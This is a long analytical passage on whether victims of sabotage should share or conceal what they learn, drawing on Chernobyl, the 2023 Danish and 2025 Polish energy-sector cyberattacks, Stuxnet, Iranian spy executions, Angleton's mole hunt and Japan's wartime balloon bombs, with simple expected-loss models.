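The other finding came from the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. Inserting the emergency rods was supposed to stop the reaction, but if the rods had been fully withdrawn, inserting them could briefly speed it up in the lower part of the core. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about this and said that the design would change. He made no changes, and nobody adopted the operating precautions he recommended. Apparently, many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. They arose at Chernobyl three years later, and the emergency rods may well have contributed decisively to the explosion, though the IAEA's advisers thought that this might never be known for certain.

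There is strong evidence that Chernobyl's staff lacked important knowledge from a sister facility. It is much less clear that the knowledge would have saved them, because the plants ignored the Ignalina finding when it did circulate. The IAEA's advisers also describe bad communication about Leningrad, which is not quite the same as internal concealment, since a lesson can get lost between two organisations without anyone ordering silence.

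The same failures could follow sabotage. Staff who receive only a new rule, such as an order to scan heavy deliveries, may not understand what they are looking for and drop the rule when it becomes inconvenient. The main difference is that a saboteur chooses where to strike next. RBMK plants ran for eleven years between the two accidents, but an attacker who knows that a weakness works has a strong reason to look for other sites that share it before their operators fix it. An early warning is therefore more valuable after sabotage than after an accident. But the attacker can also change his method if he learns of the warning, which is one reason to send it to fewer people.

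### Denmark's shared sensors

In 2023 many Danish energy companies protected their industrial control systems with firewalls from the same manufacturer, Zyxel. On 25 April, Zyxel announced a flaw that let an attacker take control of a firewall with a single packet of data and no password. On 1 May, SektorCERT, a non-profit that Danish infrastructure companies own and fund, sent its members a special warning to install the update. It had not yet seen an attack in Denmark, but information from partners abroad suggested that one was coming. On 11 May attackers struck 16 energy companies at once and took over the firewalls of 11, according to Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure*, which draws on SektorCERT's own report.

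The attackers' success rate understates what the warning achieved. They succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts, or 69 per cent, which is higher than the 0.6 assumed above for sites with no warning. But they had chosen their targets carefully, and according to SektorCERT all 16 had a vulnerable firewall. SektorCERT had about 300 members, and those that had installed the update were not vulnerable, so the companies that the warning protected are not among the 16.

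Events later that month are better evidence that the update worked. On 30 May, code for exploiting some of the flaws became public, and attempts against Danish infrastructure rose sharply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure* reports that SektorCERT's members had patched their firewalls by then. The figure of 0.1 in the nine-facility example is therefore reasonable only for sites that have patched their firewalls, not for those that have merely received an email.

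SektorCERT ran a network of 270 sensors that watched internet traffic at its members' sites, according to Help Net Security's *Danish energy sector hit by a wave of coordinated cyberattacks*. A single company could see only the traffic that reached its own firewall and might easily overlook one odd packet, but SektorCERT could compare traffic across the sector. It worked with members and suppliers through the night of 11 May and secured all 11 companies. When a second wave began on 22 May, its analysts noticed a single packet travelling to an address that Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, had used before, but they could not establish whether Sandworm was responsible.

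The attackers got into 22 companies, several of which disconnected themselves from the internet. SektorCERT says only its quick response with members and suppliers saved the infrastructure. Those members fund SektorCERT, so it has an interest in saying this, but the attackers do seem to have lost their access before they could disrupt any critical service.

The sensors also help avoid free-riding, because companies agreed to them and paid for them before any of them knew who would be attacked. Once an attack began, SektorCERT could see much of the evidence without waiting for an embarrassed victim to report it. This matters most when a flaw is new, because until the manufacturer knows about it, the first warning has to come from a victim or from someone watching the victim's network. Some of the Danish break-ins relied on flaws that were not yet publicly known, according to CircleID's *Denmark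 Encounters Largest Cyber Attack on Its Critical Infrastructure to Date* (2023).

Forescout, a security company, later disputed part of SektorCERT's account, concluding that the two waves were probably unrelated and that the second was part of a mass campaign against unpatched firewalls everywhere. In *Further analysis of Denmark attacks leads to warning about unpatched network gear*, Warminsky reports Forescout's concern that treating the attacks as aimed at one country could leave vulnerable organisations elsewhere at risk. Even a victim that publishes an attack can mislead sister facilities if it wrongly tells them that they were never targets.

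### Poland's attack in a single day

SektorCERT noted that the attackers struck many companies at the same moment, leaving no time for any victim to warn the others. Poland faced the same problem on 29 December 2025. Attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The farms kept generating electricity, but grid operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked an attempt to wipe the computers. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber-response teams, compared the attacks to arson.

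CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* shows how much the farms had in common. Each had a FortiGate device, a combined firewall and remote-access gateway, that was reachable from the internet and required only a password to log in. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of them. Once inside, the attackers logged in to controllers and other equipment with default passwords.

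At some farms, the computers that display the state of the substation had a different administrator password. The attackers tried and failed to break it, and left those computers undamaged. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that even a simple warning to change default passwords could have prevented some of the damage.

A warning on the day of the attack would have come too late, but the attackers had started preparing earlier. On 8 December they changed the settings of a control computer so that they could run commands on it remotely. On 25 December they scanned the networks and tried to log in at every affected farm that used Mikronika controllers. If someone at one farm had noticed this and warned the others, they would have had four days over Christmas to change their passwords. Nothing in CERT Polska's account suggests that anyone noticed, so this was a missed chance, not concealment.

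Between March and July 2025, an intruder explored the heat and power plant's network, concentrating on industrial control systems, and the plant's security software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attacker returned at the end of the year. But the intruder had connected through the plant's FortiGate device, so other operators would still have had good reason to check their own equipment if they had heard about the intrusion.

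A facility may also depend on the security of neighbours whose equipment is different from its own. CERT Polska later published a second report, about the hack of a heat and power plant in the same month. According to *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, a 2026 commentary from Netresec, a company that teaches network forensics, the attackers entered through a wind farm's FortiGate device, then moved through a cellular router and an industrial controller to reach the plant's control network. They stopped several Siemens controllers and set passwords to prevent the operators from restarting them. The earliest malicious activity that investigators found dated from 18 December, 11 days before the attack. If the wind farm had detected the intruder, dealt with its own equipment and told no one, the plant would not have known that the intruder might already be in its network.

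CERT Polska published its first report to share what it had learned about the attacker's techniques. The report included traces for other operators to search for and rules for detecting the malware. CERT Polska also worked with two of the manufacturers, Mikronika and Hitachi Energy, which can inform their other customers. Unlike the Danish sensors, which helped companies during an attack, these measures came too late for the 30 farms. The report is still useful to anyone with the same weaknesses who has not yet been attacked.

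CERT Polska also made disclosure less damaging for the victims by describing them by type, such as a wind farm or a manufacturing company, so readers could learn the method without learning whom to blame. The number of victims probably helped too, because no owner looks uniquely careless when attackers hit 30 farms through the same kind of device on one day. This fits Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption that an admission hurts less when others are making one too.

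### What allies need to know

A sister facility may be in another country. On 19 August 2026 several American agencies, including the National Security Agency, warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, the same type that the attackers had stopped at the Polish plant. Netresec mentions both events without claiming that they are connected. Even if they aren't, an American operator can learn from the Polish attack what an attack on these controllers looks like. Attackers can also use a compromised site against targets abroad. According to Infosecurity Magazine, attackers used some of the hijacked Danish firewalls to flood targets in the United States and Hong Kong with traffic.

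Partners in a joint project have more at stake, because they may be working inside the damaged facility. Russia was building a nuclear power reactor for Iran at Bushehr when Stuxnet spread through Iranian computers. In January 2011 Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's ambassador to NATO, complained publicly that the worm could have caused another Chernobyl there and called on NATO to investigate. His complaint was aimed at the suspected attackers and does not show that Iran had kept anything from the Russian engineers.

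The fear was probably exaggerated, since the worm targeted centrifuges and Bushehr has none. But analysts needed months to establish what the code did. A partner that doesn't know which computers are infected, or what the infection can do, has to choose between stopping work and accepting a danger it can't measure. There is no good public evidence on whether Iran knew more than it told the Russians, but if it did, its silence left them with that choice.

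A partner can also draw the wrong safety lesson from an incomplete account. When Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl disaster at a Vienna meeting in August 1986, they did not mention the fault in the emergency rods, which Soviet designers had known about since 1983. The IAEA's advisers then wrote a first report that relied heavily on the Soviet version and stressed the operators' mistakes. Analysts elsewhere struggled to reproduce the recorded power surge in their calculations and looked for a missing cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods were responsible, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The IAEA's advisers later wrote that their first report would certainly have been different if they had known about the rods.

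A commander who plans a joint military operation needs to know whether an ally's sabotaged radar or fuel depot still works. If the ally hides the damage, the plan will rely on equipment or fuel that is not available, and the allied forces may discover this only when they need it.

### The ally's dilemma

An ally that admits a breach may receive less information afterwards, because its partners no longer trust it to protect what they send. Gal-Or and Ghose report that in January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the American government, of passing details of software flaws to third parties. The company had reported those flaws in confidence, and it cut its ties with the centre. A government that learns an enemy has been reading its ally's files has at least as much reason to stop sending that ally secrets.

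The ally has to compare the certain loss from admitting a breach with the possible loss from being found out. Suppose it receives 100 intelligence reports a year from a partner. If it admits the breach, the partner holds back 20 of them. If it hides the breach and the partner discovers it anyway, the partner holds back 60. The ally loses fewer reports on average by staying silent only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Close allies often watch the same hostile intelligence services, so the chance may be well above that.

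This calculation leaves out the partner's losses, just as the first victim's left out the nine sister facilities. While the ally stays silent, the partner keeps sending secrets that the enemy may be reading. The partner may also keep relying on the same equipment. The ally can judge its own interests correctly and still harm the alliance far more than an admission would have.

The partner can give an ally more reason to report a breach by promising in advance to restore full sharing once the ally has repaired its network, and by making it clear that hiding a breach will have much worse consequences. But it can't sensibly promise to keep sending secrets to a network that an enemy has penetrated, so an honest ally will usually lose some access, at least for a while.

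The victim can limit the loss by telling each partner only what that partner needs to know. A partner that uses the same controllers needs to know how the attackers took them over, but doesn't need a full account of the damage. A partner planning a joint operation needs to know what still works, and may not need the code.

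## Why does hidden sabotage turn suspicion on engineers?

When a machine breaks and nobody can say why, managers ask who designed it, who bought the parts and who was on shift. If they don't know that saboteurs caused the failure, or know and won't say so, the remaining explanations are bad parts, bad work or treachery. Blaming the parts also casts doubt on the people who ordered and checked them.

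People who don't know that an attack took place tend to suspect engineers of incompetence. If they learn of the attack but not the method, they will wonder which colleague helped, because anyone with a key or a password might have. Admitting the attack without explaining how it was done can therefore leave an engineer worse off, since he now looks disloyal rather than careless.

A manager who knows the real cause may also let a subordinate take the blame rather than admit that saboteurs got past the site's defences.

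### What Stuxnet's makers wanted the engineers to think

The best-known account of engineers losing their jobs over hidden sabotage comes from the attackers. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with unnamed American, European and Israeli officials involved in the programme that produced Stuxnet. One planner said they had expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". A participant said the failures were meant to make the engineers feel stupid, and that this had worked. Another official said, "We soon discovered they fired people."

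According to these officials, the search for the cause also did damage. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down the whole group of 164 and checked them all for sabotage. They also removed centrifuges that had seemed to be working well. The IAEA heard that the plant's managers no longer trusted their instruments and had posted people inside to report by radio what they saw.

If the Iranians were looking for sabotage, they already suspected it. They had good reason to, since the CIA had for years slipped Iran faulty parts, including power supplies altered to blow up. But they didn't know how the sabotage was being done. The people they dismissed may have looked incompetent, disloyal, or both. Sanger's sources don't say how many lost their jobs, what work they did, or what reason Iran gave.

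These sources had an interest in describing a clever and successful operation, and parts of their story are doubtful. They date the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to the weeks after the worm became public in the summer of 2010, but Iran had already disconnected many of its machines by February. They also say that a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz. Langner thinks this explanation makes little sense and suspects that one of the sources was shifting the blame to Israel. Sanger repeated the claim about dismissals in a radio interview summarised by GBH (2012), but this does not independently confirm it.

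Langner does find the psychological part of the story convincing. Operators at an enrichment plant enter many settings by hand, so their superiors could easily have blamed them for the worm's effects. He and his colleagues had already supposed that Iran must have fired operators "or worse", and that the plant might have had trouble replacing them. Business Insider's *The Stuxnet Attack On Iran's Nuclear Plant Was 'Far More Dangerous'* quotes him as saying that the worm was meant to make Iran's control systems "appear beyond their understanding". He inferred all of this from the design of the attack and had no evidence from inside Iran.

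The dismissals probably happened, and they show that engineers can lose their jobs over an unexplained failure. But nobody has shown that an Iranian superior knew about the worm when dismissing them, so as far as anyone can tell, only the attackers were hiding the cause.

### How many innocent people does a hunt catch?

Suppose a plant has 1,000 staff and one of them is a saboteur. Security officers screen everyone with interviews, background checks and perhaps lie detectors. The screen has a 90 per cent chance of catching the saboteur and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent people. That accuracy would be very good for a loyalty test.

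The screen will flag about 0.05 × 999 ≈ 50 innocent people and, on average, 0.9 saboteurs. The chance that a flagged person is guilty is 0.9 / 50.85, or less than 2 per cent. If no insider knowingly helped with the attack, the screen will still flag about 50 people, all of them innocent.

| Whom the officers screen | Innocent people flagged | Chance of catching the saboteur | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
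|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 staff, one saboteur | 50 | 90% | 1.8% |
| All 1,000, then a second screen of those flagged | 2.5 | 81% | 24% |
| Only the 20 people who could have done it | 1 | 90% | 49% |
| All 1,000 staff, no saboteur | 50 | None to catch | 0% |

A second screen helps, but the figure of 24 per cent is right only if the two screens' mistakes are unrelated. In practice, an innocent person who is nervous in one interview will probably be nervous in the next, and having a foreign cousin will look suspicious in every background check.

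Knowing how the attack worked helps more. If investigators can show that someone must have opened a particular cabinet during a particular week, and only 20 people could have, a single screen gives nearly even odds that a person it flags is guilty, and the other 980 people don't need to be screened. But the officers can narrow the list this way only if someone who understands the method explains it to them. An engineer who could tell them that the fault came in with a delivery can't do so unless someone shows him the evidence.

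The screen is more useful when there are more saboteurs to find. If there are ten among the 1,000, about 15 per cent of the people it flags will be guilty. A security chief who believes the enemy has recruited widely will therefore trust the results more, whether or not he is right.

How an investigator uses the results matters as much as the odds. A 2 per cent chance that an engineer is a saboteur may well justify keeping him out of the centrifuge hall for a few weeks, given the damage another explosion would do, but it is a terrible reason to dismiss him and an even worse one to put him on trial.

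### Carriers who meant no harm

Stuxnet shows why it is hard to tell a traitor from someone who made a mistake. The worm had to reach computers with no internet connection, and according to Sanger the attackers relied on engineers, maintenance workers and others, "both spies and unwitting accomplices". One of the planners said there was always "an idiot around" who did not think much about the USB stick in his hand. An infected stick looks the same whether the person carrying it was paid to bring it or had borrowed it from a colleague.

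Iran's government blamed spies soon after the worm became public. In early October 2010 the intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, said Iran had detained several "spies" in connection with the cyberattacks, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Iran ‘detains western spies’ after cyber attack* (2010). About two weeks later he said the arrested "nuclear spies" had nothing to do with the worm, as The Register's *Iran* (2010) reported. The government did not explain the change. It may have arrested them for something else and found it useful to link them to the worm, or suspected them at first and then changed its mind.

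That month Salehi, the AEOI's head, admitted that staff had leaked information. The Independent described this as Iran's first public acknowledgement that nuclear personnel had spied. The leaks concerned the agency's commercial affairs and foreign purchases (Daragahi, 2010, *Iran acknowledges Western spies got inside its nuclear program*). Such information would help an attacker tamper with parts before they arrived, so Salehi's concern was reasonable.

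He responded with both pressure and inducements. The AEOI's security department began to interview staff regularly and handed out pamphlets on espionage techniques. According to Space War's *Iran halts Western spying on its nuke plants* (2010), Salehi also said that the agency had improved engineers' privileges and gained their trust by addressing their concerns. Better conditions are a sensible defence against recruiters who offer jobs abroad, and they give staff a reason to report calls from recruiters.

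But the agency had also restricted access to information that staff could previously obtain easily. Such restrictions make it harder for a spy to collect secrets, but also for an honest engineer to find out that a colleague in another building has the same strange fault. Suspicion that leads to more secrecy can therefore make the next attack harder to diagnose.

### From inspectors to security chiefs

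Abbasi, Salehi's successor at the AEOI, was still worried about infiltration in 2021. According to Iran International, he suspected some IAEA inspectors but told an interviewer that he did not want to accuse all of them because that would annoy the agency. He had survived an assassination attempt in 2010, so he had personal reasons to worry about who was passing on information.

Sanger's article gives some support to a milder version of his suspicion. It says that images from the agency's cameras at Natanz showed the results of the cyberattacks, and that news of the staff with radios circulated through the agency. So the IAEA held information that would have helped the attackers judge their success. Sanger does not report that any inspector gave it to them or helped to plant a device.

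Abbasi wanted stricter staff screening and thought some facilities should be closed even to inspectors and members of parliament. Excluding members of parliament would have kept out some of the few people able to question the security services.

A week after the explosion at Natanz in April 2021, former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad blamed the security services instead. He called for security chiefs to be prosecuted for negligence and complained that the nation paid them about $2 billion a year to guard such sites. He was out of power and held grudges, but he had identified a real conflict of interest. The services that investigate an attack are often the ones that failed to prevent it, and blaming a traitor among the engineers is more comfortable for them than admitting they guarded the site badly.

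### Arrests and executions

Iran has since executed at least three people who worked for the AEOI, all for spying for Israel. It hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear researcher, on 6 August 2025. In a video the authorities presented as his confession, he said he had met officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in Vienna and given them information about major nuclear sites, according to The New Arab's *Man executed by Iran for spying for Israel was nuclear scientist* (2025).

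On 18 October 2025 Iran executed Javad Naeimi, an engineer at Natanz. State media announced the execution without naming him. Hengaw (2025), a human rights organisation, identified him and said that interrogators had tortured him into confessing. Officials also threatened his family to keep them from talking about the case.

Mehdi Farid, hanged on 22 April 2026, is the only one of the three whose published charges included sabotage. The judiciary accused him of trying to damage his organisation's internal network with an infected flash drive supplied by Israel, according to Iran Human Rights' *Mehdi Farid, Fourth Man Hanged for Israeli Intelligence Espionage in 2026* (2026). The judiciary's news agency said he had confessed frankly, but Rudaw reports that he denied the charges during and after his trial.

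*Iran executes former atomic agency employee amid Mossad spy claims* (Salari, 2026) reports both the official account and a completely different one from Hengaw's anonymous source. According to that source, people apparently working for Israel asked Farid to help them act against nuclear scientists. He refused, went voluntarily to the AEOI's security office, reported what he knew, and handed over the money he had received. The authorities then charged him with disclosing information and working with Israel. Outsiders can't check either account.

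If Hengaw's account is true, Iran executed an employee who had done what a security department should want all employees to do. Colleagues who heard about it would hesitate to report a recruiter, or even a suspicious USB stick. Iran Human Rights' *Concern Over Fate of Death Row Espionage Defendants* describes a similar case outside the nuclear programme. Ehsan Afrashteh, who had worked in cybersecurity, realised while living in Turkey that foreign services were exploiting him. According to a cellmate, he returned to Iran by arrangement with the security agencies. Iran executed him in May 2026.

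The authorities had arrested all three executed AEOI employees before the war of June 2025, so the cases against them did not begin as a reaction to it. They detained Farid in 2023 and Naeimi in February 2024. They arrested Vadi about 18 months before his death, according to Iran Human Rights' *Rouzbeh Vadi and Mehdi Asgharzadeh Executed for Espionage and “ISIS Collaboration”* (2025).

The war seems to have made punishment harsher. A court first sentenced Farid to ten years in prison. After the prosecutor objected, another court tried him on 28 July 2025, about a month after the fighting ended, and sentenced him to death. Prosecutors may have had new evidence, but no published account mentions any. Iran Human Rights counted at least 13 executions for spying for Israel in 2025, two before the war, three during it and eight afterwards.

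Iran's executions have continued and have not been limited to nuclear staff. In September 2026 it executed Hossein Badran, whom it accused of passing on information about missile sites, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran executes man accused of Mossad ties* (2026). Earlier that year, it arrested 50 people for allegedly supplying the coordinates of critical sites.

Israel clearly had good intelligence about its targets, so some of the people Iran has executed may have been spies. Their confessions are poor evidence of whether they were. Suppose interrogators can make the guilty person and half of the 50 wrongly flagged employees confess. They would get 26 confessions, 25 of them false.

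### Angleton's mole hunt

The CIA once carried out a long hunt for traitors in its own ranks and, as far as anyone has shown, found none. In 1962 the Soviet defector Anatoliy Golitsyn provided several dozen leads pointing to American citizens, including some who supposedly worked for the CIA. James Angleton, who ran the agency's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, gave the leads to his investigators. Their inquiries into CIA officers peaked in 1964 and 1965, according to a declassified CIA history.

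Crime Library's *James Jesus Angleton*, a popular account and not a strong source, says that Golitsyn picked out 40 officers as possible moles and that investigators examined 14 of them closely. Angleton's staff had no training in this kind of investigation. Some suspects lost promotions and pay rises, though nobody produced conclusive proof against them.

David Wise, a journalist who wrote a book about the hunt, estimated that it damaged or destroyed more than 120 careers and concluded that there had probably never been a mole. Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering* reports that the agency later paid compensation under a law nicknamed the "Mole Relief Act". An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1992) says the hunt nearly halted the CIA's Soviet operations at the height of the Cold War, and that Angleton himself eventually came under suspicion. But The Intercept's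 *How the CIA Writes History* (2016) notes that the extent of the damage is still disputed. Angleton's defenders insist he protected the agency's operations far more than he harmed them.

Angleton's search for spies shows how hard it is to end a hunt when nobody knows whether there is anyone to find. Clearing one suspect doesn't end it, because the mole could still be someone else. His case can't show that concealment causes mistrust, since nobody was hiding an act of sabotage from him. After sabotage, explaining the damage can end the hunt, for example by showing that a worm arrived on a contractor's laptop. If someone senior has that explanation and keeps it from the investigators, he prolongs the hunt.

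### When the suspicion is right

Some attackers do have help from inside. Officials told Sanger that some of the people who carried Stuxnet into Natanz were spies. After the April 2021 explosion, Iran publicly named a suspected insider. Insiders also act without a foreign government behind them. The Chinese company ByteDance, for example, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model.

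Aldrich Ames, a real traitor inside the CIA, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, more than ten years after Angleton left. An organisation that refuses to suspect its own people, perhaps because an earlier hunt went badly, can miss someone like him for years.

### Would openness have protected the engineers?

If Iran's leaders had understood Stuxnet in 2009 and told the staff at Natanz, they would have removed the main reason to think the operators were incompetent, but raised the question of who had brought the worm in. Iran's later behaviour suggests it would have pursued that question aggressively. It announced arrests within months of the worm's discovery, and after acknowledging sabotage in 2020, officials spoke of "internal elements". Iran also executed more people for spying after the June 2025 bombing than before it, even though the bombing was no secret.

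Disclosure can also feed mistrust, and the Iranian evidence does not show that secrecy is its main cause. A government that already fears infiltration will look for traitors after an open attack as well as a hidden one. The case against secrecy is stronger when it keeps investigators from learning the method, because they then have to suspect all 1,000 employees instead of starting with 20.

Managers can also tell staff what the investigation has ruled out without publishing the method. If the worm could have arrived on any visitor's laptop, they can say that no employee is under suspicion just for being on shift. If they still suspect an insider, they can at least promise that nobody will be punished for reporting an odd fault or an approach by a recruiter. Staff will believe this only if the security services have kept such promises before, and Farid's colleagues may have heard that the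 services broke them.

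## When is it safer to tell fewer people?

Engineers who learn how saboteurs got in can check their own equipment, but a warning that reaches them may also reach the saboteurs. The saboteurs would then know that the victim has found their method and have reason to use it again quickly or replace it. If they can't see the damage, they may also learn that the attack worked. A warning can also alert a suspect, and others may copy the attack, as probably happened in Denmark once code for exploiting the firewalls became public.

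A warning can do this damage even if it is never made public. If it is sent to nine sister facilities, several hundred people might see it, and a single insider among them would be enough. An organisation can therefore have good reasons to keep the facts from its own staff as well as the public.

### Japan's balloon bombs

This kind of silence had its best-known success in the Second World War. In November 1944 Japan began releasing hydrogen-filled paper balloons, each carrying a few small bombs, into the jet stream, a fast high-altitude wind that carried them across the Pacific in about three days. It launched about 9,300. Roughly 1,000 reached North America, according to HistoryNet, and people there documented about 300. Japan had no good way to find out whether the balloons had arrived or where they had landed.

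American newspapers reported the first balloon finds. In early January 1945, the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to stop reporting them. They complied for months, though there was no legal penalty for refusing, while the army's list of balloon incidents grew to 150. In Bigelow, Kansas, a farmer had found a balloon in a tree, and at least 30 people probably knew about it. FBI agents and soldiers went door to door there, asking residents not to talk.

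The government shared the evidence with its own specialists. Military intelligence sent sand from the balloons' ballast bags to government geologists, who traced it to a place on the Japanese coast. According to *MIS Averts Panic in Japanese Balloon Attack*, an article by the US Army historian Stewart, reconnaissance aircraft found two hydrogen plants there, and American bombers destroyed them in April 1945.

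Japan stopped the launches the same month. Smithsonian magazine's *In 1945, a Japanese Balloon Bomb Killed Six Americans* recounts that Japanese officers later told the Associated Press they had listened to radio broadcasts, heard no further mention of the balloons, and decided the weapon was worthless. The Nuclear Museum, an American history site, says Japan heard of only one landing, through a Chinese newspaper.

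The silence probably achieved less than it usually gets credit for. Japan had just lost the two hydrogen plants, and its launch season was over anyway. *Analysis of Japanese Balloon Bombing of North America* (Brown, 1988), a student paper from a US Air Force staff college, reports that Japan's weather analysts had picked October to March as the best months. Silence helped mainly by leaving Japan little reason to plan a second season or a more dangerous cargo. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs* notes that the balloons could have carried germ weapons. The war ended in August, before another season could begin, but nobody in Washington could have counted on that in January.

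On 5 May 1945, Elsye Mitchell, who was pregnant, and five children aged 11 to 14 were on a church picnic near Bly, Oregon, when they found one of the balloons. Its bomb exploded and killed all six. Nobody had told them about the balloons. Robert Mikesh, an aviation expert quoted in Smithsonian magazine, writes that censorship "made it difficult to warn the people of the bomb danger" and that the risk had seemed justified as long as nobody was hurt.

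By then Japan had stopped launching balloons, so the silence was protecting very little, but American officials didn't know the launches had ended. At first they tried to maintain the silence. An intelligence officer told reporters to say the explosion was of "unknown origin", and rumours of robot bombers and poison gas spread. But almost immediately the army wrote a warning for schools and civic clubs west of the Mississippi, telling people not to pick up strange objects. Reporters then demanded to know why they couldn't print what officials were telling schoolchildren. A senior admiral objected that publication would "kill Americans", but his superior approved it, and on 22 May the army and navy acknowledged the balloons and the six deaths.

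The War and Navy Departments now held that "the saving of even one American life" outweighed anything Japan might gain from knowing that its balloons had landed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Japan's Rambling Balloon Barrage*. That is too simple, because if the news had led Japan to send thousands more, those balloons might have killed more people than the warning saved. The admiral's fear was reasonable, at least while Japan could still launch balloons.

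But the picnickers only needed to know that they shouldn't touch a strange object in the woods, and telling them so wouldn't have revealed anything Japan wanted to know. The army could have told schools in January that training flights had dropped dangerous equipment. This cover story would have given people a false cause but the right advice. It might not have saved the children at Bly, but they would at least have had a warning.

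### Swire's model

Secrecy worked very well against the balloons, though it often works badly in computer security. Peter Swire, an American law professor, offers a general explanation in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Hiding a defence works best against a first attack, because the attacker doesn't know what to expect. It works less well as attackers try again, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

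Swire wanted to explain why military planners assume that "loose lips sink ships" while many computer specialists say "there is no security through obscurity". Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls Swire's model semi-mathematical because it rates each factor as high or low without giving it a number. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack.

For the balloons, L was close to zero. Japan launched thousands of them and learned almost nothing from any one, so repeated launches did not weaken the secrecy. Someone who breaks into a firewall over the internet, however, knows immediately whether he has succeeded, so the victim's silence keeps very little from him.

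Swire's model also gives less support to silence after a successful attack than before one. In the usual case, a defender hides something the attacker doesn't know, such as a trap, but saboteurs already know the flaw they have just used. Silence may still keep the flaw from imitators or hide how much the victim has found out, but it will mostly keep information from the victim's own people.

The main exception is when a victim has found an intruder and is quietly watching him. Shostack + Friends Blog notes that, in Swire's account, secrecy greatly helps surveillance. The intruder may reveal his tools, his helpers and his next target, but only until he notices the surveillance. Other sites remain exposed in the meantime, so the watchers need a deadline.

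Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's claim that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel (2004) pointed out that people know whether somebody has stolen their chair but often can't tell whether somebody has hacked their computer. This makes the model hard to apply, because a victim who can't count the attacks can't judge how much the attackers have learned. The plant hit by Triton, for example, did not recognise the first attack. A victim who hides what it believes is a first attack may have missed earlier ones.

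Swire later separated security reasons for secrecy from competitive ones, as described in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A company that hides a break-in to avoid losing customers may say it is doing so to keep information from the attacker.

### How likely must a leak be?

The example of nine sister facilities can show when the danger of a leak outweighs the value of a warning. With success rates of 0.6 at unwarned sites and 0.1 at warned ones, silence cost 5.4 facilities on average and sharing 0.9. Now suppose that the warning reaches the attacker with probability q, and that he uses it to raise his chance of success at every site to 0.8. He might do this by learning what guards will look for, or which sites have not yet made repairs. A leak then means a loss of 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 facilities. The expected loss from sharing is:

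0.9(1 − q) + 7.2q = 0.9 + 6.3q

This is less than 5.4 as long as q is below 4.5 / 6.3, or about 71 per cent, so sharing is better unless a leak is more likely than that. The table shows how the answer depends on what the attacker can do with the warning.

| Attacker's chance of success after a leak | Facilities lost if the warning leaks | Silence is better if the chance of a leak is above |
|---|---|---|
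| 0.5 | 4.5 | Never |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 56% |

Even if a leak guaranteed that every later attack would succeed, silence would be better only if a leak were more likely than not. If a leak leaves the attacker with less than the 0.6 chance of success he would have against unwarned sites, sharing is better even when a leak is certain. The contents of a warning therefore matter a great deal. Advice to change default passwords gives a saboteur little new information, because he already knows they work, but a list of the sites that still use them would be very useful to him.

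The case for sharing is much weaker when few sites act on the warning. If only three of the nine do, sharing without a leak still results in the loss of 3.9 facilities. The limit then drops from 71 per cent to 1.5 / 3.3, or about 45 per cent.

The model leaves out harm to sources. Suppose the victim learned the method from an agent inside the attacker's organisation who could help prevent the loss of five more facilities in later years. A leak that exposed the agent would mean losing those five as well, so the limit would fall to 4.5 / 11.3, or about 40 per cent. The victim may also owe the agent protection, regardless of how many facilities he could help save.

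It also leaves out imitators, who might use a leaked method against other sites. And it assumes that the attacker means to strike all nine, when he may have wanted to destroy only one. In that case, the warning prevents no damage and any leak only does harm.

The safer choice can depend on whether the sites can repair the flaw before a leak reaches the attacker. If the repair takes two days and a leak takes a week to reach him, the leak hardly matters. But if the repair takes a year, the attacker has plenty of time to use what he has learned.

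### When the security service may be the leak

A 71 per cent chance of a leak is very high for a warning sent to a few careful engineers, but quite plausible for one sent to a security service the attacker has penetrated.

Former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad claims that this happened in Iran. In 2021 he said that the highest-ranking official responsible for countering Israeli spies had been an Israeli agent, but he gave no name or dates, as Iran International's *Ahmadinejad Claims Israel Infiltrated Iranian Intelligence* noted. In 2024 he told CNN Türk that the head of an Iranian unit set up to counter the Mossad had turned out in 2021 to be a Mossad agent, and that another 20 members were agents, according to Ynetnews' *Mossad infiltrated Iranian intelligence unit established to spy on Israel, Ahmadinejad says*. He also said that they had all escaped and now lived in Israel, Israel National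 News reported.

The BBC's *Israel's Mossad suspected of high-level Iran penetration* links the story to rumours of arrests in 2013 and says that a court secretly convicted the officer in charge of counter-intelligence against Israel and had him executed. This conflicts with the claim that he is living in Israel, so either the accounts concern different people or at least one of them is wrong.

Ahmadinejad's story is unconfirmed, and he is also hard to rely on as a witness. The New York Times has reported that the Mossad cultivated him from 2022. His office calls the report a fabrication, according to i24NEWS's *Ahmadinejad's office denies report of Mossad-backed regime change plot*. If the report is true, he was in contact with the Mossad when he told the more dramatic version of his story in 2024, though not when he first told it in 2021.

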